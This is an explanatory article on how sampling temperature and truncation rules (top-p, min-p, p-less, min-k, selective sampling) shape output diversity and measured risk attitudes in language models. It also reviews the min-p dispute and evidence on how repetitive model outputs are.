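# Risk attitude and output diversity in language models

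## What do risk attitude and output diversity mean in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. So do AI agents, which turn the model's text into actions such as searching the web, editing code or spending money. Output diversity is how many meaningfully different valid answers a model gives when asked the same thing repeatedly. Risk attitude is how a model weighs the average payoff against the spread of possible payoffs when it chooses between uncertain options, such as a government bond and a volatile share.

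People use the word "cautious" both for a model that keeps to its most probable wording, which is low output diversity, and for a model that picks the bond, which is risk aversion. These are different properties with different causes, although one piece of mathematics connects them.

### How a model turns scores into text

A model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

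p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

In this formula, z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the developer or user sets. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support agent with only four possible next tokens, each standing for an action.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
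|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | -1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the top token, and raising it spreads probability more evenly across the four tokens. The logits and the order of the tokens stay the same.

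The software then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the one with the highest probability. Most software also uses greedy decoding when the temperature is set to zero, since applying that temperature would mean dividing by zero. Sampling picks a token at random, with each token's chance of being picked equal to its probability. Many systems also apply truncation, which removes low-ranked tokens before sampling. With either method, the software adds the chosen token to the text and the model scores the vocabulary again.

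The model chooses from a finite set of tokens at each step, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 10^94 possible continuations of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are individually very improbable, and together these improbable outputs are called the tail.

Training shapes a model's logits in two broad stages. Developers first train a base model solely to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using demonstrations, human preferences or rewards. Temperature and truncation are applied after training and do not change the model.

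### How to count varied answers

The usual measure of how unpredictable a distribution is is its entropy, H = -Σ p_i ln p_i, which is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Entropy is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers often take its exponential, called the effective number, which is the number of equally likely options that would be just as unpredictable. A fair die has an effective number of six, and a loaded die has a lower one. For the support agent above, the effective number is about 1.6 at temperature 0.5, 2.6 at temperature 1 and 3.4 at temperature 2, out of a possible four.

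Ecologists use the same idea for species. According to *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025), a system with an effective number of h is as diverse as one with h equally abundant species. *The Vendi Score* (2022) extends the idea to items that resemble each other to varying degrees. Such measures scale sensibly; in one of that paper's illustrations, doubling the number of distinct clusters in a sample doubles the score.

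*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) applies the effective number to text generation. Its "branching factor" is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step. In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, post-trained models had a branching factor two to five times smaller than base models did. The gap could be wider at the start of an answer, for example 12 for a base model and 1.2 for a post-trained one.

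Token counts are only a proxy for diversity, because a model can word one answer in fifty ways. A better kind of measure, used in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), sorts a model's outputs into clusters with equivalent meanings and computes the entropy over the clusters, so fifty paraphrases of one answer score zero. The outputs must also be valid, because at a very high temperature a model can produce fifty different pieces of nonsense, which would add entropy without adding diversity in the sense defined above.

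### How to measure an attitude to risk

The terms for risk attitudes come from economics. A coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value, or average payoff over many flips, of $50. A risk-neutral agent considers only expected value and would trade the flip for any sure amount above $50. A risk-averse agent would accept less than $50, and a risk-seeking agent would require more.

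Economists describe these differences with a utility function, u(x), which assigns a number to each amount of money x. They assume the agent picks the prospect with the highest average utility. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the agent is risk-averse. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount the agent values as much as the gamble. The distance between this amount and the gamble's expected value shows how strong the agent's risk attitude is.

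Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, use a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

u(x) = -exp(-0.01x)

With x in dollars, the utility of $100 is -exp(-1), or about -0.368, and the utility of $0 is -1. The average for the coin flip is therefore -0.684. A sure amount has that same utility when exp(-0.01x) = 0.684, which gives x = -100 ln(0.684), or about $38. An agent with this function would take a sure $39 over the flip and would turn down a sure $37. For any gamble X the general formula is

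CE(X) = -(1/α) ln E[exp(-αX)]

where E stands for the average over outcomes and α, here 0.01, sets the degree of risk aversion. Putting α = -0.01 into the formula describes a risk-seeking agent, for which the same flip is worth about $62.

An agent with this kind of risk aversion still accepts some gambles. Dhoot and colleagues give the example of a choice between a 75% chance of $600 and a sure $5. The formula values the gamble at about $138, so the risk-averse agent takes it. Large prizes add little value, however. If the coin flip paid $1 million instead of $100, its certainty equivalent would rise only to about $69, because the utility function never exceeds zero.

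"Constant" means that the agent's risk attitude doesn't change with its wealth. Adding the same sum to every outcome multiplies every utility by the same positive factor, so an agent with $70,000 in the bank ranks gambles the same way it would with no money.

An agent's beliefs about the odds make its risk attitude harder to measure. It may decline a good bet because it dislikes variation in outcomes or because it has misjudged the odds, and only the first reason is a risk attitude. Dhoot and colleagues remove much of this ambiguity in their main tests by stating the probabilities in the question.

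### Two kinds of caution

The first kind of caution is avoiding improbable outputs. It depends on how likely the model is to generate a piece of text, whatever the text is about. The second is preferring safe options, which depends on the payoffs the text refers to.

Risk attitude and output diversity can't be inferred from each other, because a rare token can stand for a safe act and a common token for a reckless one. In the support-agent example, escalating the case and asking for clarification are arguably the careful moves, yet lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts their combined probability from 34% to 13%. A model that recommends the riskiest fund every time is perfectly predictable and strongly risk-seeking. A model could also give consistently cautious advice in varied words, for example by writing a thousand different essays in favour of government bonds.

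### Where the two meet

The formal link appears in a forced choice. Suppose a prompt describes a safe option A and a risky option B, and the model must reply with one letter. A single token then carries the whole decision. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that softmax sampling of that token is a random utility model, a standard economic description of choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and the option with the highest total wins:

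U_i = z_i + T × ε_i

The logits z_i act as the fixed utilities. The temperature T scales the shocks ε_i, which are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail.

In the proof, option i is chosen if every other option j has a shock smaller than ε_i + (z_i - z_j)/T. Since the shocks are independent, the probability of this for a given ε_i is a product of Gumbel distribution functions, each of the form exp(-exp(-s)), which simplifies to a single exponential. Averaging over ε_i gives 1 / Σ_j exp((z_j - z_i)/T), which is the softmax formula rearranged.

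Machine-learning researchers know the underlying result as the Gumbel-max lemma. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) uses it to show that the noise scale equals the temperature at a single step. Economists know the same form as the conditional logit, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. An economist has to infer a person's utilities from their choices, whereas anyone with access to a model's weights can read the logits directly.

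With two options, the log-odds equal the logit gap divided by the temperature. The table below shows two models with a gap of 1. In the risk-averse model the safe option has the higher logit, and in the risk-seeking model the risky option does.

| Temperature | Risk-averse model picks safe | Risk-seeking model picks risky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 62% | 62% |

Temperature changes how consistently a model chooses the options it ranks highest, but not how it ranks them. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a risk-seeking model choose risky options more consistently. A developer who lowers it to get more prudent investment choices will get more consistent choices, but they will be prudent only if the model already favored prudent options.

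Temperature also leaves unchanged the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which the model picks each option half the time. At that amount the two logits are equal, and a gap of zero is still zero after division by any temperature. Temperature also cancels out of the risk-aversion estimate that Buchanan and Foster use. They estimate how strongly the log odds respond to expected return and to risk, then take the ratio of the two responses. Temperature divides both, so the ratio doesn't change. But the share of safe choices moves towards one half as the temperature rises, which could be mistaken for a move towards risk neutrality.

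A logit reflects anything that raises a token's score, including the letter used to label an option, so calling logits "utilities" can overstate how well they measure preference. When Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models a choice between two identical portfolios, ten scored below 0.3 on an index where 1 means the model treats both equally. They therefore swapped the labels and corrected for the difference before estimating the models' attitudes to risk.

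Experiments have generally found that temperature has little effect on how models rank options. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), the average preferences fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated at above 0.99 across temperature settings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) found that the task around a question, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post, shifted models' preferences far more than temperature did. Both studies measured general preferences among outcomes or countries and did not test gambles directly.

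Large logit gaps can also leave temperature with almost no effect. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told models to choose between two letters with stated, unequal probabilities. Google's Gemma 4 31B, answering immediately, picked the likelier letter in all 23,040 replies, across every temperature Foster kept in the test. Random token sampling does not by itself enable a model to randomise its decisions on request.

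### Answers longer than one token

The clean result holds for one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature at each step differs from sharpening the distribution over whole answers. For example, suppose a model starts with token A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. A has only one possible continuation, while B splits evenly into two. The likeliest answer begins with A, at 40%, and the two B answers have 30% each. At temperature 0.5, the first step favours B more heavily, so the A answer falls to 31% and each B answer rises to 35%. The A answer is now the least likely, even though the ranking of tokens at each step is unchanged. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, shows that the two methods can produce almost entirely different outputs even with two-token texts.

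Temperature may affect a model's measured risk attitude when the model writes out its reasoning before choosing, as many now do. Temperature then acts on every token of the reasoning, and an early token can make the model more likely to choose one option. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) notes that temperature may therefore bias the average response, as well as changing the spread of responses. Reasoning can also change how a model ranks the options. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models reason first, the models' choices generally became more deterministic, while estimated risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two.

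## How do sampling rules treat rare outputs?

Sampling rules differ in how they treat less likely tokens. To compare them, suppose a model gives five possible next tokens, A to E, the probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. The effective number of this distribution is 3.6.

### Greedy decoding and temperature

Greedy decoding, or argmax p_i, always picks A here. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes two reasons why picking the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the best text. People often choose words to which a model assigns low probability, so greedy text is repetitive and too predictable. Greedy decoding can also miss a very likely sentence that begins with a less likely word. Beam search eases the second problem by following several candidate sequences at once, but its output also tends to be repetitive.

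Logits equal the logarithms of the temperature-1 probabilities plus a constant, so the softmax formula for temperature also works directly on probabilities:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Temperature 0.5 squares each probability and rescales, so A rises to 0.73, E falls to 0.003, and the effective number is 2.2. Temperature 2 takes square roots and rescales, so A falls to 0.35, E rises to 0.09, and the effective number is 4.5. Adjusting the temperature works well when the model ranks the tokens well but gives the top ones too much or too little probability. If E is a mistake, a higher temperature produces it more often.

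### Why cut the tail at all?

A small chance of a bad token at each step becomes a large one over a whole answer. With a 2% chance per step, the probability of at least one bad token in n steps is 1 - 0.98^n. That is 18% after ten steps, 87% after 100 and 99.8% after 300, and chatbot answers are often a few hundred tokens long. A bad token can also make later tokens worse, because the model generates them from text that includes it.

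Language models give bad tokens some probability because of how they are trained. For each token in the training text, the model receives a penalty of -ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token. The penalty is infinite if p is zero, so the model learns to leave a little probability on nearly every token. *DiffSampling* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2025) follows earlier work by John Hewitt and colleagues in describing the model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution and a smoothing distribution that gives incorrect tokens a small share. The smoothing does little harm when a model scores existing text, but it matters when the model writes, because the model can then sample an incorrect token.

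Higher temperatures make sampling from the tail much more likely, because the tail contains so many tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 one token has a probability of 90% and 10,000 others share the remaining 10% equally. At temperature 2, the first token's probability falls to about 3%, and the others' combined probability rises to about 97%.

Franceschelli and Musolesi measured a collapse of this kind in a mathematics model built on Llama 2. With top-p sampling, a truncation rule explained below, the model solved 92% of a sample of problems at temperature 1, 88% at 1.5 and 30% at 2. Between temperatures 1 and 2, the number of distinct word sequences across its outputs rose almost fivefold, but a measure of how much the outputs differed in meaning fell from 0.72 to 0.58.

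### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Top-k keeps the k highest-ranked tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 3, it leaves A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17. A fixed k makes sense if roughly the same number of tokens is acceptable at every step, but that number varies widely. "The capital of France is" has one good continuation, while "My favourite animal is the" has hundreds.

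Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, lets the number vary. It goes down the ranking and stops at the smallest n for which

p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n ≥ p

With p = 0.9, top-p sampling keeps tokens A, B and C, whose probabilities add up to exactly 0.90. This method assumes that acceptable tokens always hold about the same share of the total probability.

Min-p compares each token with the favourite instead. It keeps token i if

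p_i ≥ p_base × p_max

where p_max is the probability of the top token. With p_base = 0.1 the threshold in the example is 0.05, so min-p keeps four tokens and drops only E. Here the assumption is that a token's odds against the favourite show whether it is acceptable. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed the rule because it tightens automatically when the model is confident. In one of their examples the top five tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps three of these, whereas min-p at 0.1 has a threshold of 8% and keeps one. Min-p is therefore looser than top-p on the A-to-E distribution and stricter on this one.

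At temperature T, min-p keeps every token whose logit is within T × ln(1/p_base) of the highest. For p_base = 0.1, that window is 2.3 wide at temperature 1 and 4.6 wide at temperature 2. Min-p therefore also keeps more of the tail as the temperature rises, although more slowly than top-p does when the model is confident.

### Entropy-based rules and min-k

Some rules set the threshold from the entropy of the whole distribution. In η-sampling, for example, the threshold is the smaller of a fixed number ε and a multiple of exp(-H), which is one divided by the effective number. Both ε and the multiplier need tuning. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, propose a rule with nothing to tune. It keeps token i if

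p_i ≥ Σ_j p_j²

The sum on the right is the probability that a token sampled from the model's distribution matches the "correct" token, if the correct token is drawn independently from the same distribution. Tan and colleagues use this sum as the minimum probability a token needs to be kept, on the assumption that the model's distribution is the best available estimate of which token is correct. The negative logarithm of the sum is the Rényi entropy of order 2, which, like ordinary entropy, rises as the distribution flattens, so the threshold falls. The sum can never exceed p_max, so the rule always keeps at least one token.

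P-less is strict enough that only A passes in the example, where the sum is 0.34. Tan and colleagues report that with p-less, accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions held up across temperatures from 0.5 to 2, and that human raters preferred p-less stories to stories generated with other rules.

Min-k works on the logits. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, sort them from highest to lowest, l_1, l_2 and so on, and compute for each rank i

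w_i = (l_i - l_(i+1)) / (i × R)

where R is the distance between the highest and lowest logit. The rule cuts at the rank with the largest w_i, with a fallback for nearly flat distributions. Ding and colleagues call this point the "semantic cliff", and the rule depends on a large early drop marking the edge of the acceptable tokens. Dividing every logit by a temperature shrinks the gaps and R by the same factor, so the cutoff stays where it was. In the example the biggest weighted drop comes straight after A, and min-k also keeps one token.

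The table gives the number of tokens that each rule keeps when the software applies temperature first.

| Rule | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Min-p, p_base = 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| P-less | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Min-k | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ding and colleagues tested models at temperatures as high as 10. Accuracy fell almost to zero with top-k, top-p and min-p, while models using min-k still worked. This makes min-k more robust, but greedy decoding is also unaffected by temperature, and a rule that often keeps a single token gets some of its stability in the same way. Temperature also has no effect on any rule's cutoff if the software truncates before applying it.

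Truncation can also affect measured risk attitudes. Suppose a model must answer with one letter, for a safe or a risky option, and gives the safe letter 92% probability and the risky letter 8%. Top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1 both remove the risky letter, so the model picks the safe option every time. P-less removes the less likely of two letters unless they are exactly tied. A researcher who left truncation on would therefore see more consistent choices than the model's original probabilities would produce.

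### The dispute over min-p

Min-p became well known after the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, chose Nguyen and colleagues' paper on it for an oral presentation in 2025. They reported that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their main tests used Mistral 7B, a small open model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 31% with min-p and 28% with top-p at temperature 1. At temperature 1.5, it scored 18% with min-p and under 1% with top-p.

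On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral 7B scored 26% with min-p and 6% with top-p at temperature 2. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Mistral 7B was close to guessing under every rule, and the gap mostly reflects whether it could still produce a readable answer. The results for the larger Llama 3.1 70B are more informative. That model scored about 40% with either rule at temperature 1. At temperature 2, it scored 34% with min-p, at a stricter setting of 0.2, and 8% with top-p.

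Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that it does not support the claim that min-p is superior. They first examined a study in which people rated sets of stories for quality and diversity. The version that the conference reviewed compared min-p with top-p, but a third of the ratings in the posted data were for plain sampling with no truncation.

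Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate tests of min-p against the two alternatives in the high-diversity condition. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but in only one after correcting for the number of tests. Nguyen and colleagues had pooled all conditions, including a low-diversity one with top-p set to 0.1, into a single test. That setting is close to greedy decoding, and its outputs received very low diversity ratings.

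Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second study. They explained that the software in the first study had truncated before applying temperature, so raising the temperature could not let in more unlikely tokens under any rule. In the second study, they applied temperature first, used full-length stories and told raters to penalise incoherence. At temperature 3, top-p at 0.9 scored 1.2 out of 10 for quality, down from 7.1 in the first study, while min-p at 0.1 scored 5.8. The studies differ in other ways too, but the order of truncation and temperature may matter more than the choice between top-p and min-p.

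Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p beats the other rules only at settings where every rule performs below its best. At temperature 1, all the rules scored between about 6.7 and 7.6 for quality, and no setting at temperature 3 came near that. The revised min-p paper gives a diversity score of 7.80 for min-p at 0.05 and temperature 2, which would be the highest in the study, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.80 from the posted ratings. If 7.80 is right, this setting gives more diversity than any other, with somewhat lower quality, but if 5.80 is right, min-p at temperature 1 scores higher on both diversity and quality.

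The two sides also disagree about what a fair comparison is. Nguyen and colleagues compare rules at the same temperature, because users often fix the temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues compare each rule at its best setting, after equal amounts of tuning. They tested nine models on GSM8K, each in a base and a post-trained version, with 31 temperatures and up to six settings per rule. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reports that the choice of rule made little difference for 15 of these 18 versions, and that top-p did better for the other three. A rerun with a different prompt format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better for two post-trained Gemma 2 models.

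The original paper also used a language model to judge creative writing, comparing each setting with plain sampling at temperature 1. Min-p at 0.1 and temperature 1.5 won 56.5% of the comparisons, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. The full results include a second run of that setting with a different random seed, which won 52.9%, within the margin of error of an even split. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain sampling. Nguyen and colleagues have withdrawn a separate claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, because the search behind it returned many false positives.

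The evidence supports a narrow version of the original claim, that min-p keeps text readable for longer than top-p does when the software applies a high temperature before truncating. There is little sign that min-p beats a well-tuned alternative at ordinary temperatures, though Schaeffer and colleagues accept that it may sometimes help at high ones.

### Selective sampling

All these rules look only at the probabilities, and the same probabilities can mean very different things. The A-to-E distribution could describe five names for a character in a story, all of them fine. It could also describe five candidates for the result of a sum, of which four are wrong. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, argue that a sampling rule needs to tell these cases apart. They define the sampling risk of a partial text x as

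risk(x) = R(x) - E_v[R(x, v)]

R(x) is 1 if greedy decoding from x reaches the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average of this result over the possible sampled tokens v, with greedy decoding after each one. The risk is therefore the expected loss in accuracy from sampling at this one position.

In one example, the model is adding up the cost of football gear and has written "So the cleats cost". Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, continues with 20 and leads to the correct total of 115. If the software samples 30 instead, the model writes "30 - 20 = 10" and finishes with 105. Sampling a less likely token does less harm at most other positions in a solution, because the model can word a step in many ways without changing the result.

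Selective sampling uses greedy decoding at risky positions and samples at the others. Computing the risk directly during generation would be far too slow, since it means finishing the answer many times for every token. Troshin and colleagues instead compute the risk for a small set of problems with known answers and train a simple linear classifier to predict it from the model's internal activations. The classifier adds very little delay.

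Troshin and colleagues tested selective sampling on Llama 3.1 8B with three sets of mathematics problems, drawing 25 answers per problem and measuring diversity only among the correct ones. Selective sampling gave a better combination of accuracy and diversity than min-p, mainly at higher temperatures; below about 0.5, the two were similar. The classifier switched to greedy decoding more often at higher temperatures and on harder problems. None of the older sampling rules was clearly best, which agrees with the critique of min-p.

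The method needs training problems with checkable answers, so it is harder to apply to stories or advice. The term "sampling risk" could also mislead. It means an average loss of accuracy, which a risk-neutral agent would minimise, and has no bearing on whether the model prefers a bond to a volatile share.

### Why raising the temperature does not restore variety

Choosing where to sample still leaves the question of how many good alternatives sampling can reach. A user who wants more varied answers will usually try a higher temperature first. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 models to find out why this so often disappoints. They define two quantities for a prompt with a set V of valid answers:

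Validity = Σ p(y), summed over the answers y in V

Diversity = exp(H) / |V|

Diversity is the effective number of valid answers divided by |V|, the total number of valid answers. The effective number is calculated from H, the entropy of the model's distribution after invalid answers are removed and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Diversity ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose that A, B and D are valid in the running example, and C and E are not. Raising the temperature then increases diversity but also makes invalid outputs more likely.

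| Temperature | Validity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

Truncation cannot keep only the valid tokens A, B and D, because the invalid C ranks above D. Keeping two tokens loses D, and keeping four lets in C. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this misranking a failure of order calibration, which requires every valid token to be at least as probable as every invalid one.

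Real models fail in the same way on a much larger scale. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B began a short story with "In". The researchers forced different second tokens, let the model finish each story greedily, and had a judge model grade the results out of 10. The token ranked 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded", and its story scored 7. The token ranked 10,002nd began "In Eco-Station 42" and the one ranked 42,273rd began "In cartoons, the sky is always blue", and both stories scored 10.

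The researchers measured precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall, the share of valid continuations that remain reachable. They let the cutoff vary freely at every step, so the results cover any rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens. Even the best cutoffs had to give up recall to gain precision, and this trade-off worsened over three successive steps. Larger models did only slightly better. The validity labels are approximate, since the judge model agreed with human raters on about 81% of a sample of 100 texts.

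### How the losses compound

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove two theorems about longer outputs. The first concerns order. Call a step hard if every cutoff with high precision there must discard a fixed fraction of the valid continuations. Precision over a whole sequence is the product of the precisions at each step, and recall multiplies in the same way. A demand for high overall validity therefore leaves only a small budget of precision to spend, and most hard steps have to use a strict cutoff. The result is

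recall ≤ exp(-ρ × (m - b/η))

whenever the bracket is positive. Here m is the number of hard steps and b = -ln(required validity). A hard step costs at least ρ in log recall unless its cutoff gives up more than η in log precision.

For example, suppose that each hard step loses 10% of the valid continuations unless its precision falls below 99%, and that the user wants 90% of outputs to be valid. Only about ten steps can then use a loose cutoff. If there are 100 hard steps, the other 90 or so each lose 10%, and at most one in about 12,000 valid outputs can still appear. The theorem assumes that the software samples evenly from the tokens it keeps, so it limits which outputs can appear but doesn't address how probable each one is.

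The second theorem assumes that the model ranks all valid tokens at the top, and shows that diversity still suffers. This happens because the model lacks shape calibration, meaning that each token's probability is not proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it. Actual distributions have a very sharp head and a long, heavy tail. The proof uses a simpler geometric distribution, in which each token is q times as likely as the one ranked just above it, for a constant q below 1. Raising the temperature moves q closer to 1.

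Take a step with two valid tokens. The invalid tokens hold q² of the probability, so 99% validity requires q to be 0.1 or less. The second valid token can then be at most a tenth as likely as the first, and the effective number of valid choices is at most 1.36 out of 2. Each such step keeps no more than 68% of the diversity, and ten of them keep about 2%. In general,

diversity ≤ exp(-c × m)

where m is now the number of steps with at least two valid choices. The constant c grows with the required validity and approaches ln 2, at which point every such step at least halves the diversity. Real distributions are not exactly geometric, so the theorem explains the mechanism and should not be read as a forecast for a particular model.

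### Tests with known answers

Random digits and US states allow an exact check, because the full set of valid answers is known and each should be equally likely. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Olmo 3 7B, an open model, for sequences of two, three or four random digits, and calculated the probability of every possible sequence. A few sequences were orders of magnitude more likely than the rest. Raising the temperature made the rare sequences more likely, but the probability of invalid output grew faster. This trade-off was steeper for longer sequences, as the second theorem predicts.

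One experiment had Llama 3.1 8B name US states and included an oracle cutoff, set using the number of valid next tokens at each step but not their identities. The oracle reached 1.0 on both validity and diversity. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens first, and a very high temperature could even out their probabilities without letting in invalid ones. Top-k, top-p and min-p did worse because they could not match the cutoff to the number of valid continuations, which changes abruptly in this task. "New" has four, "North" has two and most other openings have one. When the task was to generate digits with a constraint on their sum, even the oracle fell short of perfect scores, which means that the model had ranked some invalid tokens above valid ones.

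A final experiment estimated how much diversity is lost this way in open-ended writing. The researchers built a filter that sampled only from tokens they had already labelled valid, regardless of rank. They applied it to the first two steps of the answer, then let the model generate the rest normally. They compared this filter with the ordinary sampling rules, each tuned to maximize diversity while keeping validity at 0.8 or higher. Embedding diversity is the average distance in meaning between pairs of outputs, and Self-BLEU measures how much their wording overlaps.

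| Method | Embedding diversity (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No truncation | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The spread around each diversity score is wide, at 0.11 to 0.15, and the oracle's wording is only slightly more varied than top-k's. Still, two filtered tokens were enough to produce the most varied answers of any method, so good alternatives exist in the part of the distribution that ordinary rules discard. The filter is impractical because labelling the tokens required generating and judging a complete answer for each one. A usable method would need a signal of validity that takes less computation, like the classifier in selective sampling, or training that widens the distribution.

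## How varied are the answers that models give?

Most requests, such as one for a metaphor for time, have no complete list of valid answers, unlike requests for US states or random digits. Researchers therefore compare a model's answers with one another, and the result depends a good deal on how they measure the difference.

### Ways to measure difference

Lexical measures compare texts by the words they share. A simple one divides the number of distinct runs of n consecutive words in a set of texts by the total number of runs. Such measures take little compute, but like token counts, they treat paraphrases as variety. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* that even a model with random, untrained weights could score highly.

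Embedding measures try to capture meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Identical texts have a similarity score of 1, and unrelated texts score near 0. A shared topic raises the score even when the content differs. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) show that adding "not" to "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" reverses the claim, yet the two sentences have a similarity of 0.94. Any two answers to the same prompt share a topic, so they will score as somewhat similar even if they say different things.

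Other researchers group equivalent answers and count the groups. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names doesn't qualify. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and used 1,000 to train a classifier. On the other 100 pairs, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time (71% according to the paper's appendix), so the counts contain a fair amount of error.

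Long answers can agree on some points and differ on others, so Wright and colleagues used a language model to split each answer into separate claims. They then grouped claims that imply each other and calculated the effective number of groups. False claims add as much to this number as true ones. Failing to group matching claims also inflates it, and in a check of the method, about 14% of the ungrouped claims belonged in an existing group.

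### Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models repeat themselves. Its dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 queries that have many reasonable answers, selected from real conversations between users and ChatGPT. More than half of the queries ask for creative content, and about 15% ask for ideas.

The main experiment used 100 of these queries, which human reviewers had confirmed were open-ended. Each model answered each query 50 times, with temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 from 2024.

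The average embedding similarity across all pairs of a model's 50 answers to a query was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a social media page about success, though both come from the same company.

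One query asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers from the 25 models in two dimensions and saw two main groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

With min-p sampling at 0.1 and a temperature of 2, very high similarities became less common, but 81% of response pairs still scored above 0.7 and 61% above 0.8.

For scale, Jiang and colleagues note that randomly paired responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. They caution that this is not a matched baseline for answers to the same prompt. Random pairs mostly answer different questions, so they would score low even if the models were very repetitive.

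### How much of the similarity comes from the prompt?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a fairer baseline in their reanalysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they measured how similar answers to the same prompt are when they express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified different ideas in two ways, with a language model that read the answers and with an algorithm that clustered the answers' embeddings.

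| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (language model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs, with min-p | not given | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. Some convergence remains, since the original pairs pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The new baseline could be too high because it comes from model answers. If models share a writing style that makes different ideas look alike, the comparison understates the convergence.

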